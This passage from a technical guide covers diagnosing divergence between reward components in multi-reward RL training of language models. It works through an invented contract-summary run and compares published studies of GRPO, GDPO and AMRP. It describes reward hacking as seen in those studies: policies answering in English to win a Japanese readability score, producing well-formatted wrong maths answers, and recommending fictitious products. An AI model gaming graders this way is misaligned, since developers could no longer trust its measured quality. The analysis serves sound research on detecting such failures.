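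In the invented run, scoring 1,000 contracts at four checkpoints with three graders takes 12,000 grader calls. Scoring all the checkpoints in one batch is worthwhile, even if some already have scores, because a provider may update the hosted language model behind a grader. Scores collected over several weeks would then mix changes in the policy with changes in the grader.

Re-scoring one response per prompt gives the component means, the saturation figures and a set of outputs to read. To estimate the within-group spread, the developer has to sample several responses per prompt, ideally as many as the training run used. Re-scoring only works for checkpoints that still exist, so the developer needs to decide before the run starts how often to save them.

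### Telling a real fall from noise

Accuracy in the invented run drops from 0.65 to 0.58 between steps 200 and 300. Suppose each summary either passes or fails on accuracy, and each checkpoint summarises its own random sample of $n$ contracts. If the pass rates are $p_1$ and $p_2$, the standard error of the difference, roughly the size of error to expect from chance, is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)}{n} + \frac{p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}$$

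With 200 contracts, the standard error is about 0.049, so the fall of 0.07 is only 1.4 standard errors. People usually want at least two before they rule out chance. With 1,000 contracts, the standard error shrinks to 0.022 and the same fall is 3.2 standard errors. The earlier slip from 0.66 to 0.65 is about half a standard error even with 1,000 contracts. (If the grader gives partial credit, the standard error will be no larger than this, because pass-or-fail scores have the greatest possible variance for a given mean.)

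This calculation is too pessimistic for the invented run, where both checkpoints summarised the same contracts. Some contracts are hard for any checkpoint. With separate samples, one checkpoint may happen to get more of the hard ones, but with the same contracts that kind of luck cancels out. Only the contracts whose result changed contribute to the difference. If a share $b$ went from pass to fail and a share $c$ went from fail to pass, the fall is $b - c$ and its standard error is

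$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b - c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose 110 of the 1,000 contracts went from pass to fail and 40 went from fail to pass, a net loss of 70. The standard error is then 0.012. The table also shows the result for 200 contracts with the same proportions.

| Contracts (invented run) | Sample at each checkpoint | Standard error | Size of the fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Different contracts | 0.049 | 1.4 |
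| 200 | Same contracts | 0.027 | 2.6 |
| 1,000 | Different contracts | 0.022 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | Same contracts | 0.012 | 5.8 |

So 200 contracts may be enough if the developer compares each contract's result at one checkpoint with its result at the other. That requires a score for each contract at each checkpoint, since the formula can't be applied to two averages. The pairing helps more when each contract's result is stable between checkpoints. If a contract's result at step 200 were unrelated to its result at step 300, the pairing would make no difference.

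Both formulas treat the contracts as independent. If the thousand contracts come from only thirty templates, the real uncertainty is larger, and it would be safer to average within each template and compare those averages. Comparing three components over three intervals also gives nine chances of a false positive. If nothing had changed and the comparisons were independent, at least one would pass a 5% significance test about 37% of the time, so a surprising fall is worth checking on new contracts.

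The grader can add its own noise, which can be measured by running it twice on the same saved summaries and counting how many scores change. AWS advises customers with inconsistent scores to use fixed seeds or deterministic logic, and OpenAI's model graders accept a seed and a temperature setting.

Even a difference of 5.8 standard errors shows only that one checkpoint is worse than another, not that the reward caused the decline. A second run with the same reward might have gone differently, because the random seed affects things like the order of the prompts and which responses the policy samples. Small early differences can grow, since the policy learns from its own responses.

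Suppose the developer repeats the invented run with three more seeds, and accuracy changes by −0.01, +0.02 and −0.04 over the same interval. Including the original −0.07, the average change is −0.025, with a standard error of about 0.019. The decline in the first run was real, but four runs are not enough to conclude that this reward tends to lower accuracy. Testing more contracts at each checkpoint would hardly help, because most of the remaining uncertainty comes from differences between runs. If the budget allows only one run, the developer can still reject the step-300 checkpoint but should be less confident that the reward design caused the decline.

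## Match the curves to documented runs

Once a fall in one component is too large to be noise, it helps to compare the curves with documented runs, in which three shapes recur. Reports of these runs also include details such as response length and accuracy on hard problems, which can help you decide what to check next. But some of the published explanations don't fully fit the numbers reported with them.

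### An easy component saturates while a hard one collapses

In a small experiment, a developer trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on 100 grade-school maths problems. The prompt asked for the final answer inside tags, and the reward checked only for the tags. Over 100 steps of GRPO, format compliance rose from 0.438 to 1.000 and accuracy fell from 0.228 to 0.025.

Most of the damage was done by step 20, when format had reached 0.967 and accuracy had already fallen to 0.060. After that, nearly every rollout earned the full reward, so the advantages were close to zero and provided little signal to change the policy in any direction.

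The format-only reward is equivalent to a composite reward that gives accuracy a weight of zero. When the same developer weighted accuracy at 0.7 and format at 0.3, the format score rose from 0.390 to 0.838 and accuracy from 0.258 to 0.325. Each run used one random seed and 50 evaluation problems, so the small gain in accuracy could be noise. The collapse under the format-only reward is much harder to dismiss as noise. An easy component doesn't always crowd out a hard one, although Liu and colleagues often saw models concentrate on the easier objective.

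A format score near 1 with an accuracy score near 0 can also come from a broken accuracy grader. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about training runs that went wrong, lists two causes for this pattern. The model may have learned the template without useful content, or the answer extractor may expect LaTeX when the model writes plain text. Reading a few responses that scored zero on accuracy is enough to tell which cause applies.

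### The total rises on behaviour scores while accuracy falls

Verma's main example is an agent that answers questions by searching Wikipedia. Its finished version has 4 billion parameters. An earlier version trained on a linear sum of five components:

$$R = \text{F1} + w_g\,\text{grounding} - w_c\,\text{cost} - w_r\,\text{redundancy} - w_a\,\text{invalid actions}$$

F1 measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the reference answer. Grounding compares the words of the answer with the retrieved passages. The penalties apply to tool calls, repeated queries and malformed calls. Apart from F1, every term counts the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

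At step 500, the training score was rising, and about 26.8% of the agent's answers to held-out questions exactly matched the reference. By step 1000, the training score was about 0.50 and grounding had reached about 88%, but exact matches had fallen to about 19.9%. The run collapsed at step 1302, with responses growing until they hit the length limit. Verma doubled the limit, and the run collapsed again at step 1416.

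The book's text puts the split between reward and accuracy at step 1302, but its timeline shows the split by step 1000. The difference matters when comparing another run with this one, because the slow decline and the sudden collapse may have had different causes. Doubling the length limit showed that truncation alone didn't cause the collapse, and Verma concludes that the structure of the reward did. However, a later run that also used a plain sum didn't collapse, although it performed worse than the final design, and a run rewarded on F1 alone collapsed by about step 600. A plain sum was therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for a collapse.

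The size of the earlier decline is also uncertain. The timeline doesn't give the number of questions, but Verma initially chose checkpoints using about 36 questions per dataset. With six datasets of that size, a fall from 26.8% to 19.9% would be about 1.7 standard errors if the two checkpoints answered separate samples. That is weaker evidence of a decline than the percentages suggest, though it would probably be stronger if both checkpoints answered the same questions.

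Verma calls the decline reward hacking, which could mean either exploitation or neglect. The grounding score looks exploitable, because an agent can copy words from a passage without answering the question. But the timeline also shows the agent making only about one query per question at step 1000, which is hard to reconcile with the text's claim that it learned to search a lot. Some questions need two or three searches, and when Verma raised the turn limit to four in a separate experiment, accuracy on those questions rose by about 15 percentage points. If the agent had cut its searches to avoid the penalties, accuracy would have fallen even if every grader scored correctly. There may have been a real trade-off between limiting searches and answering accurately.

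Verma's eventual fix was a gated reward, which counts the behaviour terms only to the extent that the answer is correct. Gating can help with both exploitation and neglect, so its success doesn't show which one caused the decline.

Ordinary software faults can produce similar curves. Verma describes one fault in which training and evaluation format the prompt differently, so the reward rises while the held-out score falls. A sign of this fault is a high rate of format errors in evaluation and none in training. In another, the training code includes retrieved text in the loss, and the model starts to recite passages. Both faults are worth ruling out before anyone redesigns a reward.

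### Format and length saturate while accuracy drops

Accuracy can also collapse when it has the same weight as everything else. Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on 10,000 maths problems with GRPO, using eight rollouts per problem. The reward was the sum of three components with equal weights:

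- Accuracy is 1 if the final answer matches the reference and 0 otherwise.
- Format is 1 if the response consists of a reasoning block followed by an answer block, and 0 otherwise.
- Length is 1 for responses of up to 2,800 tokens, then falls in a straight line to 0 at 3,000, where generation stops.

Between steps 35 and 40, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The rest of the total, which comes from format and length, rose from 1.187 to 1.883 out of a possible 2. Responses became much shorter, and most of them were wrong but well formatted.

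Yuan and colleagues explain this in two steps. First, responses with different component scores can have the same total, like the two invented contract summaries that both scored 0.74. They call this profile aliasing. Second, easy components improve first, and responses that satisfy them come to make up most of the rollouts, leaving few correct responses to learn from. They call this shortcut lock-in.

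The rollout accuracies show how this could happen. If every problem were equally hard, about 9% of eight-rollout groups would have no correct response at an accuracy of 0.258, and about 47% would have none at 0.090. The 47% figure would be higher if some problems were harder than others. But when format and length saturate, so that all eight responses have full scores on both, only accuracy can differ. A single correct response then gets an advantage of about 2.6, so the policy can still recover as long as it sometimes gets the answer right.

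The definitions of format and length suggest a simpler explanation that doesn't require aliasing or lock-in. A response that reaches 3,000 tokens before it finishes loses both scores. In an invented example, a long attempt finishes within the limit 60% of the time and, when it does, is correct 80% of the time. Its expected total is $0.6 \times (2 + 0.8) = 1.68$. A short attempt that always finishes but is correct only 10% of the time has an expected total of 2.1, so the reward favours it.

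The test results fit this account. With equal weights, Qwen3-4B-Instruct fell from 86.4% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 26.0% to 6.8% on the much harder AIME. The proportional drop was far larger on AIME, where problems often need long solutions.

#### The remedy: weights that follow the scores

Yuan and colleagues propose Adaptive Multi-Reward Projection (AMRP), which changes the weights during training. For each component it tracks a running mean $\mu_i$, a running standard deviation $\sigma_i$ and the latest change in the mean, $\Delta_i$. With $\bar\mu$ as the average of the means over all $K$ components, the priority and weight of component $i$ are

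$$U_i = \text{softplus}\bigl(k_s(\bar\mu - \mu_i)\bigr)\Bigl(1 + \lambda\frac{\sigma_i}{\mu_i}\Bigr)\,\text{softplus}(-k_p \Delta_i), \qquad w_i = K\,\frac{U_i}{\sum_j U_j}$$

A tiny constant also prevents division by zero. The function $\text{softplus}(x) = \ln(1 + e^x)$ is a smooth version of $\max(0, x)$. The first factor is large for components that lag behind the others, the second for unstable ones, and the third for stagnant or falling ones. The constants $k_s$, $\lambda$ and $k_p$ set the strength of each factor. A developer who wants unequal weights can multiply each $U_i$ by a fixed preference.

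Suppose only the first factor is applied to the invented contract run at step 300, with the original weights as preferences and $k_s = 5$. Accuracy is well below the average of the three scores, so its weight would rise from 0.50 to about 0.77. The weight on coverage would drop from 0.30 to 0.15, and the weight on format from 0.20 to 0.08. With those weights, the total would have fallen by about 0.027 between steps 200 and 300 instead of rising by 0.018.

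The table gives each component's average test score, out of 100. The maths tests are MATH-500, AMC and AIME. For the cited answers, the model receives retrieved passages. Its reward is the sum of a correctness score and a score for how well its citations support the text.

| Model and task | Component | Untrained | Equal weights | AMRP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct, maths | Accuracy | 55.9 | 37.5 | 60.7 |
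| | Format | 25.6 | 94.4 | 70.2 |
| | Length | 56.4 | 94.2 | 69.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, cited answers | Correctness | 33.7 | 37.4 | 65.7 |
| | Citation | 46.8 | 81.0 | 85.4 |

Yuan and colleagues stress that this failure can occur even when every component is valid, which makes it a case of neglect. The citation results support them well. With AMRP, the Llama model scored higher on both components, so the equal-weights policy was dominated and the loss of correctness was avoidable. The citation grader's score may well have been correct in one of their examples, where the retrieved passages name the right answer, Rob Davies, but the model writes a fluent, properly cited description of the Department of Trade and Industry and never answers the question.

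The maths results are less clear. AMRP gained 23 points of accuracy over equal weights but lost about 24 points on format and 25 on length. Its test scores add up to 2.00 on the original equal-weights reward, compared with 2.26 for the policy trained with equal weights. Equal weights therefore led to the higher total, whereas the lock-in explanation would suggest that they kept the policy from reaching a better one. It is unknown whether another policy could have scored high on all three components, so the run may include a real trade-off between accuracy and finishing within 3,000 tokens.

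Equal weights didn't always hurt accuracy. DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base improved from 8.5 to 15.9 with the same reward. Under PPO, Qwen3-4B-Instruct ended at 54.3, only slightly below its untrained score. The collapse must therefore depend on the model and the training algorithm as well as the equal weights.

The main results come from single runs. Under equal weights, the MATH-500 score fell by more than five standard errors, so that policy clearly got worse on those problems. AMRP's improvement over the untrained model is less certain. Its MATH-500 score rose only from 86.4 to 86.6, so nearly all of the gain comes from AMC, which has 83 distinct problems, and AIME, which has 30. The researchers ran each of those problems 32 times but always took the model's most likely next token, so the repeats add little information. On AIME, the gain amounts to about two problems.

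AMRP also relies on the graders being sound, as the paper acknowledges. In the invented run, coverage has the lowest score at step 0, so the same calculation would raise its weight from 0.30 to about 0.44. If the coverage grader were faulty, AMRP would push the policy towards the fault from the start.

### When there is also a judge's score

A developer can measure quality with an independent judge, an evaluator that plays no part in the reward. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) sorts failures by which way the grader's and the judge's scores move between checkpoints. The policies were about the size of GPT-2, and a learned reward model supplied the training reward. Two commercial models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, judged the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 10.

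| Grader's score | Judge's score | Abahana's label | What to examine next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking | Responses on which the two disagree most |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse | KL divergence, response length, repeated text and recent changes to the settings |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment | Good responses that the grader marks down |
| Any direction | Two judges move in opposite directions | Evaluator gaming | Repeated judge calls and human ratings |

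When the grader's score rises and the judge's falls, one of them is probably wrong, and reading the responses may show which. In one of Abahana's examples, a policy answering a question about tax software began recommending products called UberTax and LyftTax. The reward model's score rose, while the judges' scores fell from 6 and 7 to 2 and 4.

If both scores fall, the policy isn't benefiting from a flaw in the grader, so the training process is probably a better place to start than a grader audit. The collapse at step 1302 in Verma's run seems to fit this pattern, since the training score fell too.

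When judges disagree, the measurement itself may be unreliable. On a request for a private address, one judge's score fell from 5.5 to 2 while the other's rose from 1 to 3, a disagreement that averaging the scores would have hidden. A person would need to read the response to tell whether it got better or worse.

Abahana also compared checkpoint averages with changes on individual prompts. In 3 of 12 settings, the averages showed no reward hacking although some prompts did. Scores for each prompt are therefore worth keeping, but a label on a single prompt is weak evidence. Reward hacking was most common under PPO without a KL penalty, in 37 of 256 comparisons. Both scores moved in only 120 of the 256, and the four combinations of direction occurred 37, 30, 27 and 26 times. If the scores moved randomly and independently, each combination would occur about 30 times. Many of the 37 could therefore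 be noise, especially because almost any change counted as a movement and each judge scored each response only once. The study also used just 64 prompts and no human ratings.

If coverage rises and accuracy falls under a composite reward, a judge of overall helpfulness may well give lower scores even though the coverage grader is sound. That would look like reward hacking in Abahana's scheme. To test the coverage grader, the judge has to assess coverage alone.

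### Where the invented run fits

The invented contract run is closest to Verma's search agent. Its format score saturates, as in the maths runs, but accuracy falls sharply only after that, and nearly all of the offsetting gain comes from coverage. Coverage, like grounding or citation quality, can improve even when the summary contains false statements.

The match suggests checking whether the new errors in the saved summaries are in the passages about newly covered clauses or in statements that were correct at step 200. It also suggests checking whether the summaries name more clauses without explaining them, like the cited answer that never mentioned Rob Davies. Splitting accuracy by contract length would also help. If most of the loss is in long contracts, the page limit becomes a more likely cause, as the token limit was in the maths run.

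The match doesn't identify the cause, though. Verma's run could itself involve exploitation, neglect or a trade-off, so resembling it doesn't rule any of them out. None of Abahana's labels applies yet, because no judge has scored the invented summaries. We also can't tell from the match how likely it is that something has gone wrong. People are more inclined to write about runs that failed, and Verma's book is explicitly a collection of failures, so runs with similar curves and harmless causes are probably missing from the record.

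## Check whether the training algorithm caused the divergence

Accuracy could fall in the invented contract run even if all three graders were perfect. GRPO normalises only the weighted total, which can give one component most of the influence over the update, whatever weights the developer chose. A developer can check for this mostly from the logs and test it with a short rerun, so it is worth doing before auditing any grader.

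### What a single normalisation loses

Liu and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example of two rollouts and two reward components, each scored 0 or 1. If one rollout totals 0 and the other totals 1, the mean is 0.5 and the sample standard deviation is 0.707, so the advantages are −0.707 and 0.707. If the totals are 0 and 2, the gap and the standard deviation both double. The advantages stay the same, so a response that satisfies both graders gets no more credit than a response that satisfies one.

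Their method, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), normalises each component separately within the group and then adds the results. For rollout $j$,

$$A_j = \sum_i w_i \, \frac{r_{i,j} - \text{mean}(r_i)}{\text{std}(r_i)}$$

A final step normalises these sums over the whole batch, so that updates don't grow as the developer adds components. Training without this step occasionally failed to converge. The table shows the advantages before this step, with equal weights.

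| Graders that each rollout satisfies | Totals | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; one | 0, 1 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| None; both | 0, 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −1.414, 1.414 |
| One; both | 1, 2 | −0.707, 0.707 | −0.707, 0.707 |
| Only the first; only the second | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the last row, the two normalised scores cancel, so GDPO can't distinguish between the rollouts either. With equal weights, the same happens to three rollouts scored (1, 1, 0) on one component and (0, 0, 1) on the other, because each second score is one minus the first. Liu and colleagues write that GDPO gives these rollouts non-zero advantages, but with equal weights that is true only of each component's normalised scores before they are added together.

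When GDPO does separate equal totals, it gives a higher advantage to the rarer success. Suppose four rollouts score (1, 0, 0, 0) on one component and (0, 1, 1, 0) on the other. The first three rollouts have the same total, so GRPO gives them the same advantage. GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.63 and the next two 0.37 each, because only one rollout succeeded on the first component while two succeeded on the second.

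Normalising each component separately helps a hard component that few rollouts satisfy, but it also magnifies rare failures on an easy component. If 15 of 16 summaries have a perfect format score and the other scores zero, the failing summary gets a normalised format score of −3.75, even if its fault is trivial.

### The component with the widest spread dominates

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, had already proposed almost the same method, without the batch step. They were concerned about a different flaw in GRPO: a component whose scores vary more within a group has more influence on the advantage. Let $s_i$ be the within-group spread of component $i$ after weighting, and $s$ the spread of the total. In a very large group, the correlation between the component and the advantage is

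$$\text{corr}(r_i, A) = \frac{s_i^2 + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{cov}(w_i r_i,\, w_j r_j)}{s_i \, s}$$

If the components are uncorrelated, this reduces to $s_i / s$, and its square is the component's share of the total's variance.

Suppose that after step 200 of the invented run, coverage has a within-group spread of 0.30 and accuracy has a spread of 0.10. (Format has saturated, so its spread is close to zero.) The weighted spreads are $0.3 \times 0.30 = 0.09$ for coverage and $0.5 \times 0.10 = 0.05$ for accuracy. If the two are independent, the share of coverage is

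$$\frac{0.09^2}{0.09^2 + 0.05^2} = \frac{0.0081}{0.0106} \approx 0.76$$

So coverage accounts for about 76% of the variance that drives the update, although accuracy has the larger weight.

A wide spread may also be mostly noise. Ichihara and colleagues tested this on a multi-armed bandit, a toy problem in which a policy repeatedly picks one of a set of options, here 50. Each option had a hidden value, and three rewards roughly matched that value, with noise of standard deviation 10, 1 and 0.1. The least noisy reward was by far the most informative. Across five random seeds, GRPO learned slowly or not at all from the two less noisy rewards, while their method learned from all three.

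### Negative correlation can push a component down

If a contract's more complete summaries tend to be less accurate, the covariance in the formula is negative. Accuracy has the smaller weighted spread, so its numerator can fall below zero. With the invented figures, this happens when the correlation between the two components is below $-0.05/0.09 \approx -0.56$. GRPO then reinforces summaries that are less accurate on average than the rest of their group.

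| Correlation between coverage and accuracy (invented run) | Coverage with advantage, GRPO | Accuracy with advantage, GRPO | Coverage with advantage, separate normalisation | Accuracy with advantage, separate normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.86 |
| −0.5 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.80 |
| −0.7 | 0.84 | −0.20 | −0.14 | 0.80 |

At a correlation of −0.7 between accuracy and coverage, GRPO would tend to raise coverage and lower accuracy, as happens between steps 200 and 300, even if every grader worked correctly. Normalising the components separately would protect accuracy but push coverage down slightly, because accuracy's larger weight (0.5, against 0.3 for coverage) would take full effect. With equal weights, separate normalisation would give each component a correlation of $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with the advantage, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the components.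 This is positive unless $\rho = -1$.

*Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (Chen, van Krieken and colleagues, 2026) points out that negative covariance also shrinks the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. Suppose two components each have a weighted standard deviation of 0.05. If they are independent, the total has a standard deviation of 0.071, and a grader error of 0.01 changes a rollout's advantage by about 0.14. If their correlation is −0.99, the total's standard deviation is only 0.007, and the same error changes the advantage by about 1.4, so the policy learns largely from grader noise.

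Separate normalisation prevents this on any single prompt. But if most prompts in a batch have the same conflict, the summed advantages will be small across the batch, and GDPO's batch step will scale them back up. Without a batch step, the updates get weaker.

### Two divergences in one maths experiment

Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a small reasoning model, for 500 steps on 40,000 competition-level maths problems. A response earned one point for a correct final answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. The length grader only counts tokens, so a response can't earn the length point without meeting the limit.

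Under both GRPO and GDPO, the length reward reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness dipped. Liu and colleagues take the dip as a sign that the two rewards compete. Correctness then recovered better under GDPO and continued to improve. Under GRPO, it began to fall after about 400 steps, even though the average length reward stayed almost perfect. The longest responses in each batch also grew sharply, which was not visible in the average.

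In this experiment, separate normalisation prevented the later divergence but not the early one. A developer who compared the two methods only over the first 100 steps would have missed most of the benefit.

Their tool-calling experiment gives clearer evidence of an avoidable loss, because the results are averages over five runs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with rewards for correct tool calls and correct format. The table shows scores on the Berkeley Function Call Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use.

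| Method | Accuracy | Correct format |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 17.9% | 4.7% |
| GRPO | 30.2% | 76.3% |
| GRPO without the standard deviation | 29.3% | 0% |
| GDPO | 32.8% | 80.7% |

On average, GDPO did better than GRPO on both measures. The gains were smaller on a model with 3 billion parameters, at 1.7 points for accuracy and 0.6 for format. *BalCapRL* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues, 2026) reports that separate normalisation also beat GRPO with continuous scores for image captions, and Chen and colleagues report an average accuracy gain of 2% on questions about images.

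Leaving out the standard deviation is simpler, but it did not fix the problem in the tool-calling runs. The model never learned the format, although its correctness reward rose about as high as under GDPO. The change does distinguish totals of 0 and 1, which give advantages of −0.5 and 0.5, from totals of 0 and 2, which give −1 and 1. Some developers already leave out the standard deviation to avoid a bias related to question difficulty.

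Liu and colleagues attribute this failure to instability, but the reward ranges suggest a more specific explanation. Correctness had six times the range of format. Leaving out the standard deviation doesn't change the balance between components within a group, but it lets groups whose responses differ in correctness produce much larger updates than groups whose responses differ only in format.

### When the grader really is at fault

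Separate normalisation suppressed a real case of exploitation in translation experiments by Ichihara and colleagues. They trained models of about 3 billion parameters to translate English into readable Japanese or Chinese. The reward combined an automatic readability score with BLEURT, a learned metric that compares a translation with a reference.

Under GRPO, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct learned to answer in English when asked for Japanese. One such answer scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. Much the same happened with Chinese, where the researchers also tried to fix the grader by adding a large penalty for text that a language detector didn't recognise as Chinese. In the table, the win rate is the share of comparisons with the untrained model that each policy won, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

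| Training method | Readability grader | Outputs not in Chinese | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | – | 14.7% | 50.0% |
| GRPO | Original | 68.7% | 33.2% |
| Separate normalisation | Original | 5.6% | 71.7% |
| GRPO | Patched | 1.2% | 71.5% |
| Separate normalisation | Patched | 0.6% | 74.0% |

With the original grader, separate normalisation reduced non-Chinese outputs to below the untrained rate, even though the grader still gave credit for the wrong language. BLEURT probably now had enough influence to outweigh the reward gained from the exploit. Patching the grader and keeping GRPO worked about as well. A developer who saw the divergence vanish after changing the algorithm could easily conclude, wrongly in this case, that the grader was sound.

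Leaving out the standard deviation didn't help on this task, and 70.7% of outputs were not in Chinese. Larger groups made the divergence worse under GRPO. In Japanese translation with another model, increasing the group size from two rollouts per prompt to six raised readability from 0.77 to 0.87 and lowered BLEURT from 0.67 to 0.64. With separate normalisation, the same increase changed both scores by only 0.01.

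The researchers also tried dividing each component by a fixed standard deviation measured in advance, and again saw no exploitation. They conclude that giving each component a reasonable scale matters more than normalising within every group. The fixed version is less reliable when the data vary, because other translation sets had different statistics. The results would be more convincing with human ratings, which the researchers acknowledge they lack.

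### Measuring the imbalance during training

Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues (2026), in *Two is better than one*, measured how strongly each of two rewards drove the updates. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on maths problems without reference answers. One reward is higher when a rollout's final answer agrees with those of other rollouts. The other, self-certainty, is higher when the model predicts each next token more confidently.

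At every step they split the training loss into a part from each reward and calculated each part's gradient with respect to the log-probabilities of the generated tokens. When they added the rewards before normalising, the gradient from self-certainty was 10 to 20 times as large as the gradient from agreement. When they normalised the rewards separately, the two gradients were of similar size. By step 280, accuracy on GSM8K, a test of grade-school maths, was 46.5% when the rewards were added first and 67.2% when they were normalised separately.

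The gradient measurement adds little to what the spreads already show. In the paper's formula, the two parts differ only in each reward's contribution to the advantage, so the ratio of the gradients is close to the ratio of the spreads. A developer can get almost the same figure from logged scores without changing the training code. The accuracy figures are better evidence, because the two runs differed only in whether the rewards were added or normalised first.

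But neither reward checks whether an answer is right. A model trained on self-certainty alone ended up repeating a short template and never gave an answer. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the model exploiting self-certainty, which the imbalance made more rewarding.

### Does a single total hide what separate dimensions reveal?

Umer, Mohsin and colleagues (2026), in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning*, make a stronger claim for separate normalisation. Their reward model compares pairs of responses along several learned dimensions, three in the main experiments. The algorithm averages each response's comparisons with the rest of its group, normalises each dimension separately and takes a weighted sum. They claim that this can reject responses that exploit a single dimension, even when any scalar (single-number) reward would have to score those responses higher.

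Their proposition compares a balanced policy with an exploiting one that does better on one dimension and worse on all the others. Let $H$ be the exploiter's weighted gain in advantage and $D$ the sum of its weighted losses. If $D > H$, the exploiter has the lower total advantage. To prove this, they subtract the balanced policy's total from the exploiter's, which gives $H - D$.

An ordinary composite reward also favours the balanced response whenever the weighted losses exceed the weighted gain. Umer and colleagues contrast their method with GRPO by assuming a scalar reward that already scores the exploiter higher. GRPO then favours the exploiter, but their method would too if $H$ were greater than $D$. The proposition therefore doesn't show that a scalar reward must miss what separate dimensions can detect.

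What separate normalisation does change is the size of $H$ and $D$. In the invented run, suppose a padded summary scores 0.30 higher on coverage than a careful one and 0.15 lower on accuracy. The plain sum prefers the padded summary:

$$0.3(0.30) - 0.5(0.15) = 0.090 - 0.075 = +0.015$$

With spreads of 0.30 and 0.10, the padded summary is one spread ahead on coverage and 1.5 spreads behind on accuracy. After separate normalisation, the careful summary wins:

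$$0.3(1) - 0.5(1.5) = -0.45$$

Separate normalisation can also reward an exploit that the plain sum would penalise. Early in an exploit, when few summaries contain padding, coverage might have a spread of only 0.05 and accuracy a spread of 0.20. A padded summary that gains 0.10 on coverage and loses 0.10 on accuracy would then score 0.02 lower under the plain sum, but $0.3(2) - 0.5(0.5) = 0.35$ higher after separate normalisation. Separate normalisation gives more weight to whichever component varies less, and that may be the one with the faulty grader.

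Unlike a scalar reward, their pairwise model can represent a circular preference, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. But the averaging step gives each response a single score on each dimension, so the final advantages still rank the group from best to worst.

The experiments support this better than the proposition does. Umer and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0, which has 805 prompts and uses a GPT-4 model as judge. When they normalised all dimensions with one mean and standard deviation instead of separately, the win rate fell from 56.5% to 52.3% and responses became about 31% longer. GRPO with a conventional reward model reached only 41.9%, but that comparison changes both the reward model and the algorithm.

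They also found that normalisation can amplify noise. With six dimensions instead of three, the win rate fell to 55.7%, which they attribute to extra dimensions that carried little information.

Their method tracks each dimension's share of the variance and adjusts the weights when the shares drift too far from their starting values. A very sensitive threshold gave worse results than no adjustment. They explain that variance sometimes concentrates on a dimension for legitimate reasons. In the invented run, the shares would shift as format saturated, even if no grader had a fault. A change in the shares is therefore a reason to look further, but only weak evidence of exploitation.

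### Why papers call this reward hacking

Like Liu and colleagues, other researchers describe the neglect of a component as reward hacking. Ichihara and colleagues define reward hacking as overfitting to a misspecified reward model, but they also use the term whenever GRPO optimises a high-variance component and ignores the others. Yuan and colleagues use the term in the title of their paper on the maths runs with format and length rewards.

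One can argue for the broad use because the composite reward is itself a proxy for what the developer wants. If the total rises while the summaries get worse, one could say that the policy has exploited the total, whether the flaw lies in a grader or in how the algorithm combines the scores.

The narrower use is more helpful for someone who has to fix the run, because rewriting a sound grader would leave the imbalance in place. When a paper reports reward hacking, it helps to look for an output that scored high on a component but lacked the quality that component measures, such as the English sentence that scored 0.99 for Japanese readability. A short, wrong maths answer with a full score for length doesn't count, because the answer is short.

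### Run the check

1. Using rollouts from just before the divergence, calculate the weighted within-group spread of each component. Then calculate each component's correlation with the advantage, after subtracting the prompt's mean. If the correlation for the falling component is near zero or negative, the update is doing little to protect it.
2. Restart from a checkpoint saved before the fall, once with the original algorithm and once with separate normalisation. Keep the prompts, weights and learning rate the same. The run with the original algorithm is a control, since restarting can change the outcome by itself.
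3. Compare every component on the held-out prompts, and repeat both runs with another seed if the budget allows.

For the invented run, this means restarting from step 200 and training to at least step 300. Liu and colleagues link to versions of GDPO for the training libraries TRL (Hugging Face), verl and NeMo RL (NVIDIA).

On a hosted service that doesn't let the customer change the algorithm, dividing each weight by the component's spread is a rough substitute. In the invented run, this gives $0.5/0.10 = 5$ for accuracy and $0.3/0.30 = 1$ for coverage. If format keeps its weight of 0.2, splitting the remaining 0.8 in that ratio gives accuracy 0.67 and coverage 0.13. Rescaling format in the same way would be a mistake, because its spread of 0.02 would give it $0.2/0.02 = 10$, twice as much as accuracy, although the policy has almost nothing left to learn from it.

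If accuracy now holds while coverage rises as far as before, the original algorithm caused at least part of the accuracy loss. A trade-off can't explain that part, because the rerun produced a policy with the same coverage that avoided it. The coverage grader could still be faulty, as the readability grader was in the translation experiment.

If neither score moves much, the divergence may have vanished only because the policy has stopped learning. Ichihara and colleagues saw something like this when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with a general reward model that favours long answers and a length reward that favours short ones. GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 and lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. With separate normalisation, the scores ended at 5.51 and 0.44, close to where they began. They regard staying near the starting model as the best outcome when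 two important rewards conflict, but that outcome gives little evidence of what caused the original divergence.

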